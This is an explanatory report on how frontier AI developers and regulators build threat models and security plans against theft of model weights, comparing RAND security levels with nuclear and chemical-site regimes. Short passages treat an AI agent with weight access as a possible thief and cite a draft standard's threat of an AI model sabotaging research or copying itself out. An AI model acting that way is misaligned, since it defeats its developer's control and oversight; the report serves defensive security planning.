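# Threat Models and Security Plans for Frontier AI Developers: Requirements, Upkeep and Enforcement

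## What threat models, security plans and resilience documents are

Threat models, security plans and resilience documents are records that an organisation uses to prepare for attack. The threat model describes what the organisation protects, who might attack it, how they could reach it and what the consequences would be. The security plan commits the organisation to specific protections against those threats. Resilience documents are procedures and test records that show how the organisation detects and limits an attack, recovers from it and repairs the weakness that the attack exploited. Nuclear operators, chemical plants and the makers of medical devices and cars write versions of these documents, mostly because the law requires it. Governments have begun to ask for something similar from frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

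Those demands are meant to address two dangers, model theft and misuse. Model theft means taking a model's weights, or the secrets needed to rebuild the model, without permission. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without going through its developer. Misuse means using a model, whether stolen or lawfully accessed, to cause serious harm, for example by launching a cyberattack or building a biological weapon.

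### One employee, three documents

In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps one set of model weights, a two-terabyte file, on a cluster of servers. One of its researchers has permission to read the file because she fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. A foreign company offers her money for a copy.

A developer's threat model should have an entry for an employee whom an outsider pays to steal the model's weights. The asset is the weights, and the attacker is the employee, who has access to them. Her route is to copy the file to a less guarded server and send it out from there over the internet. The consequence is that the buyer can run the model for as long as it likes.

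The developer commits to a control on that route in its security plan. Staff can reach the weights only through software that lets them train and query the model without giving them the file, and a second person must approve any exception. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND, recommends both measures against insiders. Much of the field's vocabulary also comes from this report.

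The resilience documentation assumes that the control fails. Suppose the researcher gets round the software, and the only line out of the cluster carries 10 megabytes a second. Copying the whole file then takes about 56 hours. If an alarm on unusual outgoing traffic goes off after one hour and an engineer cuts the line, the researcher has 36 gigabytes, less than 2 per cent of the file. If nobody reads the alarm until the next day, she has 43 per cent. The developer therefore writes down who receives the alarm, who may cut the line, how staff withdraw the researcher's access and search for other copies, and how they close the gap afterwards. It also keeps records of its drills, since those are the only evidence that staff can stop the copying within an hour.

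Each document depends on the one before it. If a developer leaves its own staff out of the threat model, its security plan will protect only against outsiders, and its drills won't rehearse theft by an employee. Nevo and colleagues describe a version of this gap. The second of their five levels of protection does not cover insiders, whom they count among the biggest risks for a system at that level. If the developer later gives an AI agent the same read access as the researcher, it needs to add the agent to the threat model as a possible attacker, may need to add a control to the plan, and needs to simulate a theft by the agent in the next drill.

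After most break-ins a company can recover, for example by restoring a wiped server from a backup, but it cannot retrieve a stolen copy of a model's weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers also lose control of weights they release on purpose. For theft, then, most of the useful work falls within those 56 hours. Nevo and colleagues ask for rapid incident response, with protocols and money set aside for it, but they do not cover how to limit the harm once a model has been stolen.

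### Safety, security and the stolen model

Safety concerns the harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that people do to the system. A chlorine leak at a chemical plant is a safety failure. The theft of a chlorine cylinder from the plant is a security failure, though it can also harm people nearby if the thief opens the cylinder.

With AI models, the second kind of failure leads directly to the first. Developers use safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters, checks on users and monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so a thief who copies only the weights does not take them. The model also learns in training to refuse harmful requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, but a thief can remove it by fine-tuning. Nevo and colleagues name only two other things a thief needs to run a stolen model without restrictions.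 One is computing power, which they estimate costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other is the model's architecture, its internal layout, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

Theft of the model's weights therefore undoes the safety team's work as well as the security team's. A developer can spend months testing the model's refusals, but their effect still depends on whether a single researcher can take the weights out of the building.

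### What a developer has to protect

The weights come first because a single file holds the result of very expensive training. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They also focus on weights because they are comparatively easy to guard, since the file is huge and few staff need to read it in raw form. Even so, they report that at least one leading model, and perhaps two, leaked irreversibly, citing cases at Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

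Training secrets are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These secrets are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They sit in code, in documents, on screens and in people's heads. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A bandwidth cap, which slowed the researcher down, would not prevent that kind of leak.

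A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without those resources can still sell the method to somebody who has them.

A developer must also protect its safeguards from both tampering and disclosure. An attacker can do harm without copying anything, by switching off a filter or by planting material in the training data that makes the finished model misbehave when triggered.

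That leaves access to the running model, which the developer sells. A customer who tries to misuse the model never holds the weights. Every request passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse it, record it, close the account and improve the filter. The developer has none of these controls over someone who has stolen the weights. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that guarding against misuse by customers matters, but confine their analysis to the theft of weights. One kind of misuse, distillation, is also a form of theft, in which a customer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a second model on them. In 2024 the RAND team rated it a poor method for everyone except the strongest states, and warned that this could change very quickly.

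### RAND's attackers, routes and levels

Before 2024, some AI companies had already promised to protect their models in proportion to the danger, but outsiders could not tell what a given set of measures would stop. Nevo and colleagues wanted to provide a common language for this. They interviewed 32 people, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They then compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get to the model weights, from the interviews and the literature. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

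The vectors fall into nine categories. Several cover ordinary computer crime: running malicious code, stealing passwords, and breaking or bypassing access controls. Another covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The rest extend well beyond hacking and include wiretaps, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

The team then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined each security level by the class it should withstand.

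| Level | Attacker | Size of one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled staff, industrial spies |
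| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | A handful of operations worldwide |

By definition, a system at any of the first four levels can "likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while a system at the fifth "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, which is a much weaker standard.

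To link attack vectors to security levels, the team and its experts scored how likely each vector is to succeed for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance that one operation succeeds against an ordinary technology company with basic protection, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. A successful operation brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, but stealing them may take several. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for the top state operations. As a starting rule, the team assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the matching vector. Protection against the bribed researcher therefore starts at SL3, which introduces the restrictive software and the second approver.

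Each level's benchmark lists the measures that the team considers roughly the minimum, including those from the levels below. At SL2, the developer gathers all copies of the weights on a few monitored servers and starts hiring outsiders to test its defences by attacking them. At SL3, it reduces the number of people with access, adds an insider-threat programme and layers its defences so that one failure does not expose the weights. The team judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, which would mean protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that developing the missing technology might take five years.

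The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about states, and several national security specialists said that most state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores for SL4 and SL5 are therefore the least certain in the report, and probably too low. The scale also measures attackers in people, weeks and dollars, so any tool that lets one hacker do the work of ten moves that hacker up a class even though the definitions haven't changed. A developer that reached SL2 in 2024 and has changed nothing since may therefore no longer be at SL2.

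### The scale in use

Nevo and colleagues wrote that their benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Others have since brought the scale somewhat closer to being both.

Developers borrowed RAND's security levels for their frontier AI frameworks, the published documents that describe how they assess and manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose security levels are "generally aligned" with RAND's, a phrase it criticises as vague. The developer explains that the phrase refers to RAND's goals and principles, not the listed measures. Outsiders can therefore tell which attacker the company has in mind, but can't check its controls against RAND's list.

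The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from several AI companies, published a first draft standard of security controls for the top level a year later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) opens with a threat model that takes up less than a page and has all the parts in the definition above. The attacker is RAND's fifth class. The assets are the company's most capable models, the research that would help a rival match them, the data that goes in and the answers that come out. The aims are confidentiality (nobody copies the assets), integrity (nobody alters them) and availability (they keep working). The routes include insiders, suppliers, physical intrusion, network attacks and side channels, which are signals, such as stray radio emissions, that reveal what a machine is doing.

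The draft then describes how to protect the weights. They sit in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other protection can still copy the weights only very slowly. The drawback is that larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues also list the threat of an AI model that works against its developer. Such a model could sabotage research or copy itself out, much as a disloyal employee might. They give this threat no plan of its own. They expect the defences against states to cover much of it, and leave specific measures to a later version.

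RAND extended its scale of security levels to training secrets in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five attacker classes and list 44 attack vectors, six of them new, such as reading over a researcher's shoulder or getting a former employee to reveal information. A company can protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

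The scale is also used to grade companies. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. This rating deserves caution because it is a judgement reported by anonymous sources, and the scale has no official examiner. If it is right, both companies can keep out most criminals but are exposed to methods that only states can manage. Nine vectors in RAND's 2024 score table fit that description (eight according to the accompanying text), including armed break-ins and planted job candidates.

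### The parts of a regime

A scale can describe how well a company protects a model, but whether the company has to protect it depends on the governance regime. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) divides such regimes into four parts: institutional capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement.

Institutional capacity is the authority, money and expertise of whoever runs the regime. An agency may have the legal right to read a security plan but no staff who could recognize a bad one.

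Requirements state what the regulated company must do, and come in several styles. A prescriptive rule sets the method, such as having two people approve every copy of the weights. A performance standard sets the result and leaves the method to the company. It might require that no single employee can remove the weights, even if bribed. A risk-informed rule demands more as the danger rises, so a model able to help with a biological weapon needs stronger protection than a weaker one. Many regimes mix the three. Nevo and colleagues write that a company can follow a very flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one draws the company's attention away from its own weak points and towards the list of requirements.

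Compliance verification means checking whether a company meets a requirement, for example through audits, inspections, tests or reports. How hard this is depends partly on the style of the rule. An inspector can confirm the two-person rule from an approval log, but to confirm the performance standard, somebody has to play the bribed employee and try to get the file out.

Enforcement means driving companies to comply through fines, orders to correct a fault, suspension of operations, publication of the failure, or loss of a benefit such as the right to sell to the government.

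Regimes from different industries use different names for all this, and five questions make them comparable.

1. **Who writes the threat model?** The operator knows its own systems best, while a government may know more about hostile states. Public bodies do sometimes write one for a whole class of sites: NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, analyses the threats to AI data centres in general.
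2. **Who approves the plan?** It may be a regulator, a customer, or the company itself. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues the company's own security chief or site security manager accredits its facilities.
3. **What triggers an update?** Some rules set a date. Others wait for a change in the system, an incident, or news about what attackers can now do.
4. **Who checks?** The checker can be an employee, an auditor whom the company pays, or a government inspector, and may read the documents or stage an attack.
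5. **What follows failure?** An operator that neglects its plan may have to correct it by a deadline, pay a fine or shut down. Under a voluntary scheme it may face nothing worse than embarrassment.

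## Nuclear plants: plans approved by the regulator

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the plant's operator each provide part of a nuclear power plant's threat model. The NRC describes the attackers that the plant must be able to defeat. The operator works out what those attackers would target and how to stop them, and writes the result into security plans that the NRC must approve.

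### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is a regulator's description of the attacker that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, much as engineers design a dam to withstand a flood of a stated size. The NRC has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979 and revises them when it judges that the danger has changed.

The public version appears in *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It describes attackers who are well trained, know which equipment to hit and are willing to kill or die. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. An insider may help them by disabling alarms, or only by passing on information. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, and they may use a vehicle bomb on land or water. The last item on the list is "A cyber attack", with no further detail.

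The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb, which the NRC keeps secret. RAND, by contrast, publishes the size of each class of attacker. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a set of rule changes proposed that June, mentions the design basis threat's focus on non-state actors. RAND's top two classes, which both work for states, are outside that focus.

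The NRC defines separate threats for sabotage and theft. Every nuclear power plant must guard against sabotage, which could release radiation. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also be able to stop thieves because of the amounts of material, such as highly enriched uranium, that they handle. These factories are a closer parallel to an AI developer than the power plants are.

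### From the attacker to the plan

The NRC issued its cyber security rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, in 2009. It requires an operator to first analyse its computers and networks and identify the ones it must protect. These are the systems used for safety, security and emergency response, plus any supporting equipment whose failure would harm them. The industry calls them critical digital assets. A computer that controls a cooling pump would be on the list, while the payroll system probably wouldn't.

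Operators care where that boundary falls because they have to protect every asset on the list. In June 2014 their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned for a narrower definition. The NRC (2021) turned it down seven years later.

Next, the operator writes a cyber security plan explaining how it will meet the rule at its own site. Besides prevention, the plan must cover how staff will detect an attack and respond in time, limit the consequences, correct the weakness that the attacker used and restore the affected systems. The plan that the regulator approves therefore includes much of what an AI developer would put in its resilience documentation.

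The rule is a performance standard, and operators look to guidance for the methods. The NRC published its own guide, Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), and also endorsed a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute. Both list 147 security controls. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), 54 of the 55 operating plants based their plans on the industry template and one used the NRC's guide. Almost all plants therefore have very similar plans, even though the rule allows flexibility.

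The operator submits its cyber plan as an amendment to its operating licence. Once the NRC approves the plan, the operator must follow it as a condition of the licence. It is one of four plans that the NRC approves under the eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*. The others cover physical security, the training of guards, and the response to an attack.

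The operator doesn't have to submit its detailed procedures or site-specific analysis, although inspectors may read them. The NRC therefore formally approves the promises in the plan but not the analysis behind them. If an operator has left an important machine off its list, an inspector has to find the omission later.

Existing plants had to submit their plans by 23 November 2009. By the end of 2012 they had put the most urgent measures in place, such as cutting key systems off from outside networks and controlling portable drives, and most had finished the rest by the end of 2017. The NRC made cyber security part of its routine inspections in 2022, thirteen years after it issued the rule.

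### What keeps the plan current

Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), an operator may change an approved plan without the NRC's prior approval if the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness, but it must send the NRC a description within two months. Any other change needs approval first, through another licence amendment. The NRC's *Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans* makes the same distinction for stores of spent fuel.

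Suppose a plant's safety computers send data out through a device that physically cannot carry anything back in. The operator can replace the device with a newer one of the same kind and report it afterwards, but it needs the regulator's permission to replace it with an ordinary firewall, which an attacker might get through. The weak point is that the operator makes the first judgement about whether a change needs permission.

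Other duties apply even when the plan stays the same. The operator must evaluate any modification to a critical digital asset before making it. At least every 24 months, people who don't run the security programme must review all of it and report to the plant manager and to someone more senior at the company. A change of staff, procedures, equipment or buildings that might harm security requires a review within 12 months. The operator must keep its records until the NRC terminates the licence, and superseded versions for at least three years. It must also test its intrusion alarms at least every seven days and its on-site communications at the start of every guard shift.

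The NRC can also change the threat that plants must defend against. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it imposed new security requirements by order, without waiting to write a general rule, and approved the plants' revised plans in October 2004. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) made similar requirements permanent, about five years after the orders had changed what plants did.

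### Inspections and mock attacks

Inspectors check cyber security mostly through documents and interviews. They first request information 120 days before a visit, then send two more requests and choose a sample of systems to examine closely. Two inspectors spend a working week at the plant with outside specialists, walking through the site and questioning staff. Staff from headquarters and the other regions later discuss the findings with the inspectors, and the region that carried out the inspection may then change its severity ratings.

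Since 2022 these inspections have found hundreds of deficiencies across the plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General called the inspection programme "fundamentally robust", but criticised unclear guidance that operators and inspectors interpret differently. The NRC has 24 qualified cyber inspectors with about three years' experience on average, and eight have less than one year. Its contractors provide much of the specialist knowledge.

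The NRC also tests physical security with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises. A mock enemy with the abilities described in the design basis threat tries to reach and disable vital equipment while the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides wear laser gear that registers hits. The NRC began these exercises in 1991 and, after September 2001, increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three.

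The exercises can reveal failures that an inspector reading a document would miss. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of them and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Under the NRC's procedures at the time, inspectors treated an ineffective exercise as a deficiency and graded its seriousness. The cyber inspections include no comparable staged attack on the plant's computers. That gap would matter a great deal for an AI developer, since a thief would be more likely to break in through the network than to enter the site physically.

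Counts of findings are harder to interpret. NRC security inspections produced a total of 64 findings in 2025, 48 per cent fewer than in 2024, although the number of inspections fell by only 10 per cent. The NRC attributes the fall in findings to fewer problems in areas such as cyber security and to its own move towards inspections that concentrate on the largest risks. Findings may therefore have fallen partly because inspectors checked less.

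An absence of incident reports is just as ambiguous. American nuclear plants have a specific duty to notify the NRC of cyber incidents, yet none has ever made a notification under it. The NRC explains that operators have instead used the older channels for safety and security events. Counting only cyber notifications would therefore miss any incidents reported through those channels.

### Keeping the threat model secret

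A real attacker could learn from a detailed description of the attacker a plant can defeat how much force would be enough. The NRC therefore publishes only an outline in its rules and restricts the details to people who need them, including the operators that must design defences against such an attacker. Operators must protect their security plans in the same way. Current rules allow such information only on computers with no network connection, but the NRC has proposed letting staff view it over a network with strong controls.

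This secrecy does not apply to inspectors, who may read, copy and take away any record the rules require. The NRC tells the public whether a security finding at a power plant is of very low significance or more significant, but withholds the details of the more significant ones to avoid revealing weaknesses. Congress receives a public report every year with a non-public enclosure.

The arrangement lets a government share what it knows about attackers without publishing it. It also means outsiders cannot judge whether the design basis threat is tough enough, or whether a particular plant could meet it. They have to trust the regulator, so its independence and competence matter more than they would in an open system.

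### Enforcement and the Sellafield case

The NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or order a change to a licence. In the most serious cases it can suspend or revoke the licence, which shuts the plant. Most findings are far too minor for that. In 2025, all but two of the 64 findings were in the lowest grades of seriousness.

Britain offers a fuller public example of what happens when an operator departs from its plan. Nuclear sites there must also follow a security plan approved by the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. In June 2024 Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, pleaded guilty to three offences spanning 2019 to 2023. It admitted failing to protect sensitive nuclear information on its network as its plan required. It also admitted failing to arrange annual checks by authorised testers of its office IT and its operational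 technology (the computers that monitor and control equipment).

In October 2024 Westminster Magistrates' Court fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253 in costs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation said after the sentencing that significant shortfalls had lasted for a considerable time and had left systems vulnerable to unauthorised access and loss of data. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the shortfalls. When it announced the charges, it had said there was no suggestion of a risk to public safety.

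The offence was failing to follow the approved plan, so the prosecution didn't have to prove that an attack had succeeded. Two of the three charges concerned missing tests, which are much easier to prove than inadequate security. The fine was modest, however, at less than 0.02% of Sellafield Ltd's annual spending of more than £2 billion, most of which is public money.

### Lighter oversight in 2025 and 2026

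In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and concentrate on credible risks. The agency has since decided on some changes and proposed others.

| Subject | Existing arrangement | New arrangement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cyber inspections | Every two years | Every three years | Decided, April 2026 |
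| Three-yearly mock attack | NRC runs it | Operator runs it and NRC observes | Decided, after the current cycle ends in 2028 |
| Review of the security programme | At least every 24 months | Timing depends on risk | Proposed, June 2026 |
| Armed responders on site | At least ten | Operator decides the number | Proposed, June 2026 |
| Guards' tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year | Proposed, June 2026 |

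The April decision, recorded in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), also replaces eight of the eleven security inspection procedures with two broader ones. One of the eight covered changes to security plans, which the operator itself evaluates. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the agency expects the new programme to use about half the previous resources and to concentrate on how plants perform instead of on lists of separate requirements.

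The mock attacks have caused the sharpest disagreement. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC official Jeremy Groom argues that operators will make the scenarios more realistic because they know their own sites. The NRC will still choose the target, but it will stop labelling results as effective or ineffective, which Groom expects to shift attention from winning to learning.

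In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist who follows nuclear security for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objects that plant managers will have a conflict of interest when they test their own guards. Lyman compares the new exercises to professional wrestling. The group's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* reports that the NRC was about to adopt an industry plan for the exercises when the 2001 attacks interrupted this, and that Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to run them.

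Groom is probably right that operators can design harder scenarios than visiting officials can, but operators may not want to. The decision also moves away from mock attackers supplied by the NRC. NRC staff don't have to present their plan for the change until June 2028, so it isn't yet clear how much control the agency will keep. Without the labels, it will also be harder for outsiders to notice if results get worse.

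The June proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, and nearly all of the savings would go to the industry. The NRC would cut about 19 per cent of the controls in its cyber guide, though only one plant based its plan on that guide. The proposal would also reward safer designs by exempting operators from most of the physical protection rule if they showed that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a radiation release above a set limit, even with no guards or staff to intervene.

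The public comment period ended on 27 July. The proposal was apparently still not final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order.

### Applying this to model weights

A regulator can describe an attacker for a data centre much as it does for a reactor, since both are buildings with fences, guards and staff. The comparison is weaker for attacks over the network, because nuclear plants cut their critical systems off from the internet, while a developer earns money by connecting its models to it. The developer could isolate its master copies, as the SL5 draft standard proposes, but the copies that serve customers must still answer requests from outside.

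Theft of model weights is also harder to detect than theft of uranium. A fuel factory keeps accounts of its uranium, so a theft shows up as a shortfall, but copying weights leaves the original in place. Evidence of the theft has to come from records of who opened the file and what left the network. An AI regime would therefore need to put much more effort into testing logs and alarms, and into making sure that an intruder can't erase the logs.

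The choice of attacker would also be more contentious for AI. The NRC can concentrate on non-state groups, but foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of model weights. If a regulator included them in a design basis threat, it would be requiring private companies to defeat governments, and RAND's researchers thought no developer could yet do that against the most capable states. If the regulator left them out, developers could comply fully and still have their weights stolen.

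AI development also moves faster than the nuclear industry. Nuclear operators took eight years to put the 2009 rule fully into practice, at plants that run for decades. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a plan tied to one model or one cluster of servers could be out of date before a regulator approved it. If reviews took place every 24 months, developers would release several generations of models between them.

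The rule on changes would transfer better because it is triggered by events rather than dates. A developer that wanted to give an AI agent access to its weights would first have to evaluate the effect on security, and would need permission if the change weakened its plan. But developers make such changes far more often than plant operators do, so a slow regulator would either delay their work or lead them to describe every change as harmless. Requiring prior approval only for the most dangerous models could limit this problem. Rules for chemicals and pathogens are already tiered by hazard in this way.

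The NRC can also revoke the licence of a plant that breaks its security plan, and the plant cannot operate without one. American AI developers need no such licence to train or sell a model, so RAND's proposed regime for them would need a different sanction.

Misuse by customers has no nuclear counterpart. People who buy electricity from a power plant can't use it to make the reactor do harm, but an AI developer's customers get access to the model that might be dangerous.

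## Dangerous chemicals and pathogens: plans against theft

A thief who takes a drum of explosive ingredients from a warehouse, or a vial of anthrax from a laboratory, can use it as a weapon far from the owner's fences and guards. Stolen model weights are dangerous for the same reason. Two sets of US rules address this kind of theft. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) governed high-risk chemical sites from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let the programme's authority expire. The select agent rules, which remain in force, govern dangerous pathogens and toxins.

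### Sorting chemical sites by hazard

Under CFATS, the owner of a site first had to count its chemicals. The rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) set a threshold for each of more than 300 "chemicals of interest". The threshold was 100 grams in total for certain materials used in chemical weapons, while an owner could ignore propane in tanks of up to 10,000 pounds. When assessing the risk of theft, the owner counted only chemicals in packaging made for transport, presumably because a thief could carry those away.

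An owner whose stock reached a threshold had 60 days to complete an online survey called the Top-Screen. The Department of Homeland Security, which later ran the programme through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk. If so, it placed the site in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. The tier depended on how much harm an attack could do, how vulnerable the site was and how great the terrorist threat was. If an owner didn't reply, the department could presume that the site was high-risk and ultimately order it to stop operating.

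This stage excluded most sites. In 2023 about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical sites counted as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress had exempted some other sites altogether, including public water systems, however much chlorine they held.

The sorting relied heavily on figures from site owners. GAO checked one of them, the distance at which a toxic cloud from the site could seriously injure people. The Washington Times (2015) reported that owners had given the wrong distance for more than 2,700 of about 6,400 sites. For at least 1,200 sites the distance was too short, which could have put a dangerous site in too low a tier. The department later introduced checks on the data and revised its scoring method, according to HSToday, a homeland security news outlet.

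### From assessment to approved plan

The owner of a high-risk site then wrote a security vulnerability assessment, which served as the site's threat model. In it, the owner identified the site's critical assets, described the threats to them, looked for weaknesses, estimated how likely an attack was to succeed and compared countermeasures. The threats had to include outsiders, insiders, and outsiders with inside help. The department could name methods of attack that a plan had to address, such as a vehicle bomb, but CFATS had no direct equivalent of the nuclear regulator's design basis threat. The department could also make an owner revise the assessment when attackers adopted a new method.

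The owner then had to write a site security plan with a measure for every weakness in the assessment. The plan also had to meet 18 performance standards on subjects such as fences, storage, theft, sabotage by insiders, cyber attacks, background checks, drills and records. One standard required the owner to detect an attack early enough, and delay it long enough, for guards or police to respond. A developer makes the same calculation when it limits how fast data can leave its servers.

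The department could reject a plan for failing a standard, but not for lacking a particular measure. It approved a plan only after reviewing it on paper and inspecting the site. It also had to approve the vulnerability assessment, so it could notice a missing threat before the plan took effect. At nuclear plants, the regulator formally approves only the plan.

| Step | Who acted | Timing |
|---|---|---|
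| Top-Screen survey | Owner | Within 60 days of reaching a threshold |
| Vulnerability assessment | Owner | Within 90 days of the department's notice |
| Site security plan | Owner | Within 120 days of the department's notice |
| Paper review, inspection and approval | Department | No deadline in the rules |
| First compliance inspection | Department | Usually 12 to 18 months after approval |
| New Top-Screen | Owner | Two years after approval in Tiers 1 and 2, three years in Tiers 3 and 4, and within 60 days of a material change |

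The new Top-Screen restarted the process. Under eCFR's *Submissions schedule*, an owner that made a material change to its site or operations had to report it without waiting for the next regular date. The department then decided whether the owner must also revise its assessment or plan. Owners had to audit their own compliance every year. For each drill, they recorded the participants, the equipment tested and any lessons that might improve the plan.

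Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and normally gave 24 hours' notice, far less than the 120 days that nuclear operators get before a cyber inspection. If an inspector found a violation, the department could order the owner to correct it. If the owner disobeyed, and only then, the department could fine it up to $41,093 a day or order it to stop operating. An owner could therefore neglect its plan for years, correct the problem when ordered to, and pay no fine.

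### A backlog and old guidance

The department struggled to keep up with the process. Claims Journal (2014) reported a Senate study's finding that, seven years after the programme began, 3,972 sites had not yet had a compliance inspection. A spokesman replied that the department had approved 750 security plans in the previous two years. At that rate it would have needed more than ten years to approve plans for 4,000 sites, although each site was supposed to begin the process again after two or three years.

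The department published its cyber security guidance in May 2009 and expected to update it from time to time, but nobody was responsible for doing so. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the department had not reviewed the guidance in more than ten years. Staff had compared it with newer national guidance in 2014 and 2015 and noted possible improvements, such as protecting removable drives, but the department did not change the document. Two industry associations told GAO that their larger members were already using newer standards. Small companies, which had less expertise of their own, were the most likely to rely on the old guidance.

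Inspectors assessed cyber security by reading policies and network maps, interviewing staff and touring server rooms. They did not try to break into the networks, or touch them at all, for fear of disrupting the plant. They could ask staff to demonstrate that a control worked, but staff could refuse if company policy forbade it. In 2019 the programme had 136 inspectors and only two specialist cyber analysts for about 3,300 sites.

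That was less alarming than it sounds, because the department estimated that 76 per cent of the sites made little use of networked systems to control or protect their dangerous chemicals. Only 4 per cent depended on them heavily. Every frontier AI developer depends heavily on networked systems, so a regulator for AI would need far more cyber specialists per site and would need to let them attack the systems they inspect.

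It is also hard to know how much safer CFATS made the sites. In 2018 GAO recommended that the department measure how much its inspections reduced vulnerability, but by April 2020 the department had not done so.

### What ended in July 2023

CFATS always depended on temporary authorisations from Congress, which renewed it for four years in 2014 and for another 15 months in 2019. Later extensions took it to July 2023. That month the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), an attempt to bring the bill before the Senate failed on 26 July. The authorisation expired two days later.

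The department lost almost every power described above. A notice on CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources* page says that the agency can no longer make owners report their chemicals, inspect their sites or require them to follow the security plans they had spent years getting approved. The rules still appear in the government's online code, so a reader could easily mistake them for current law.

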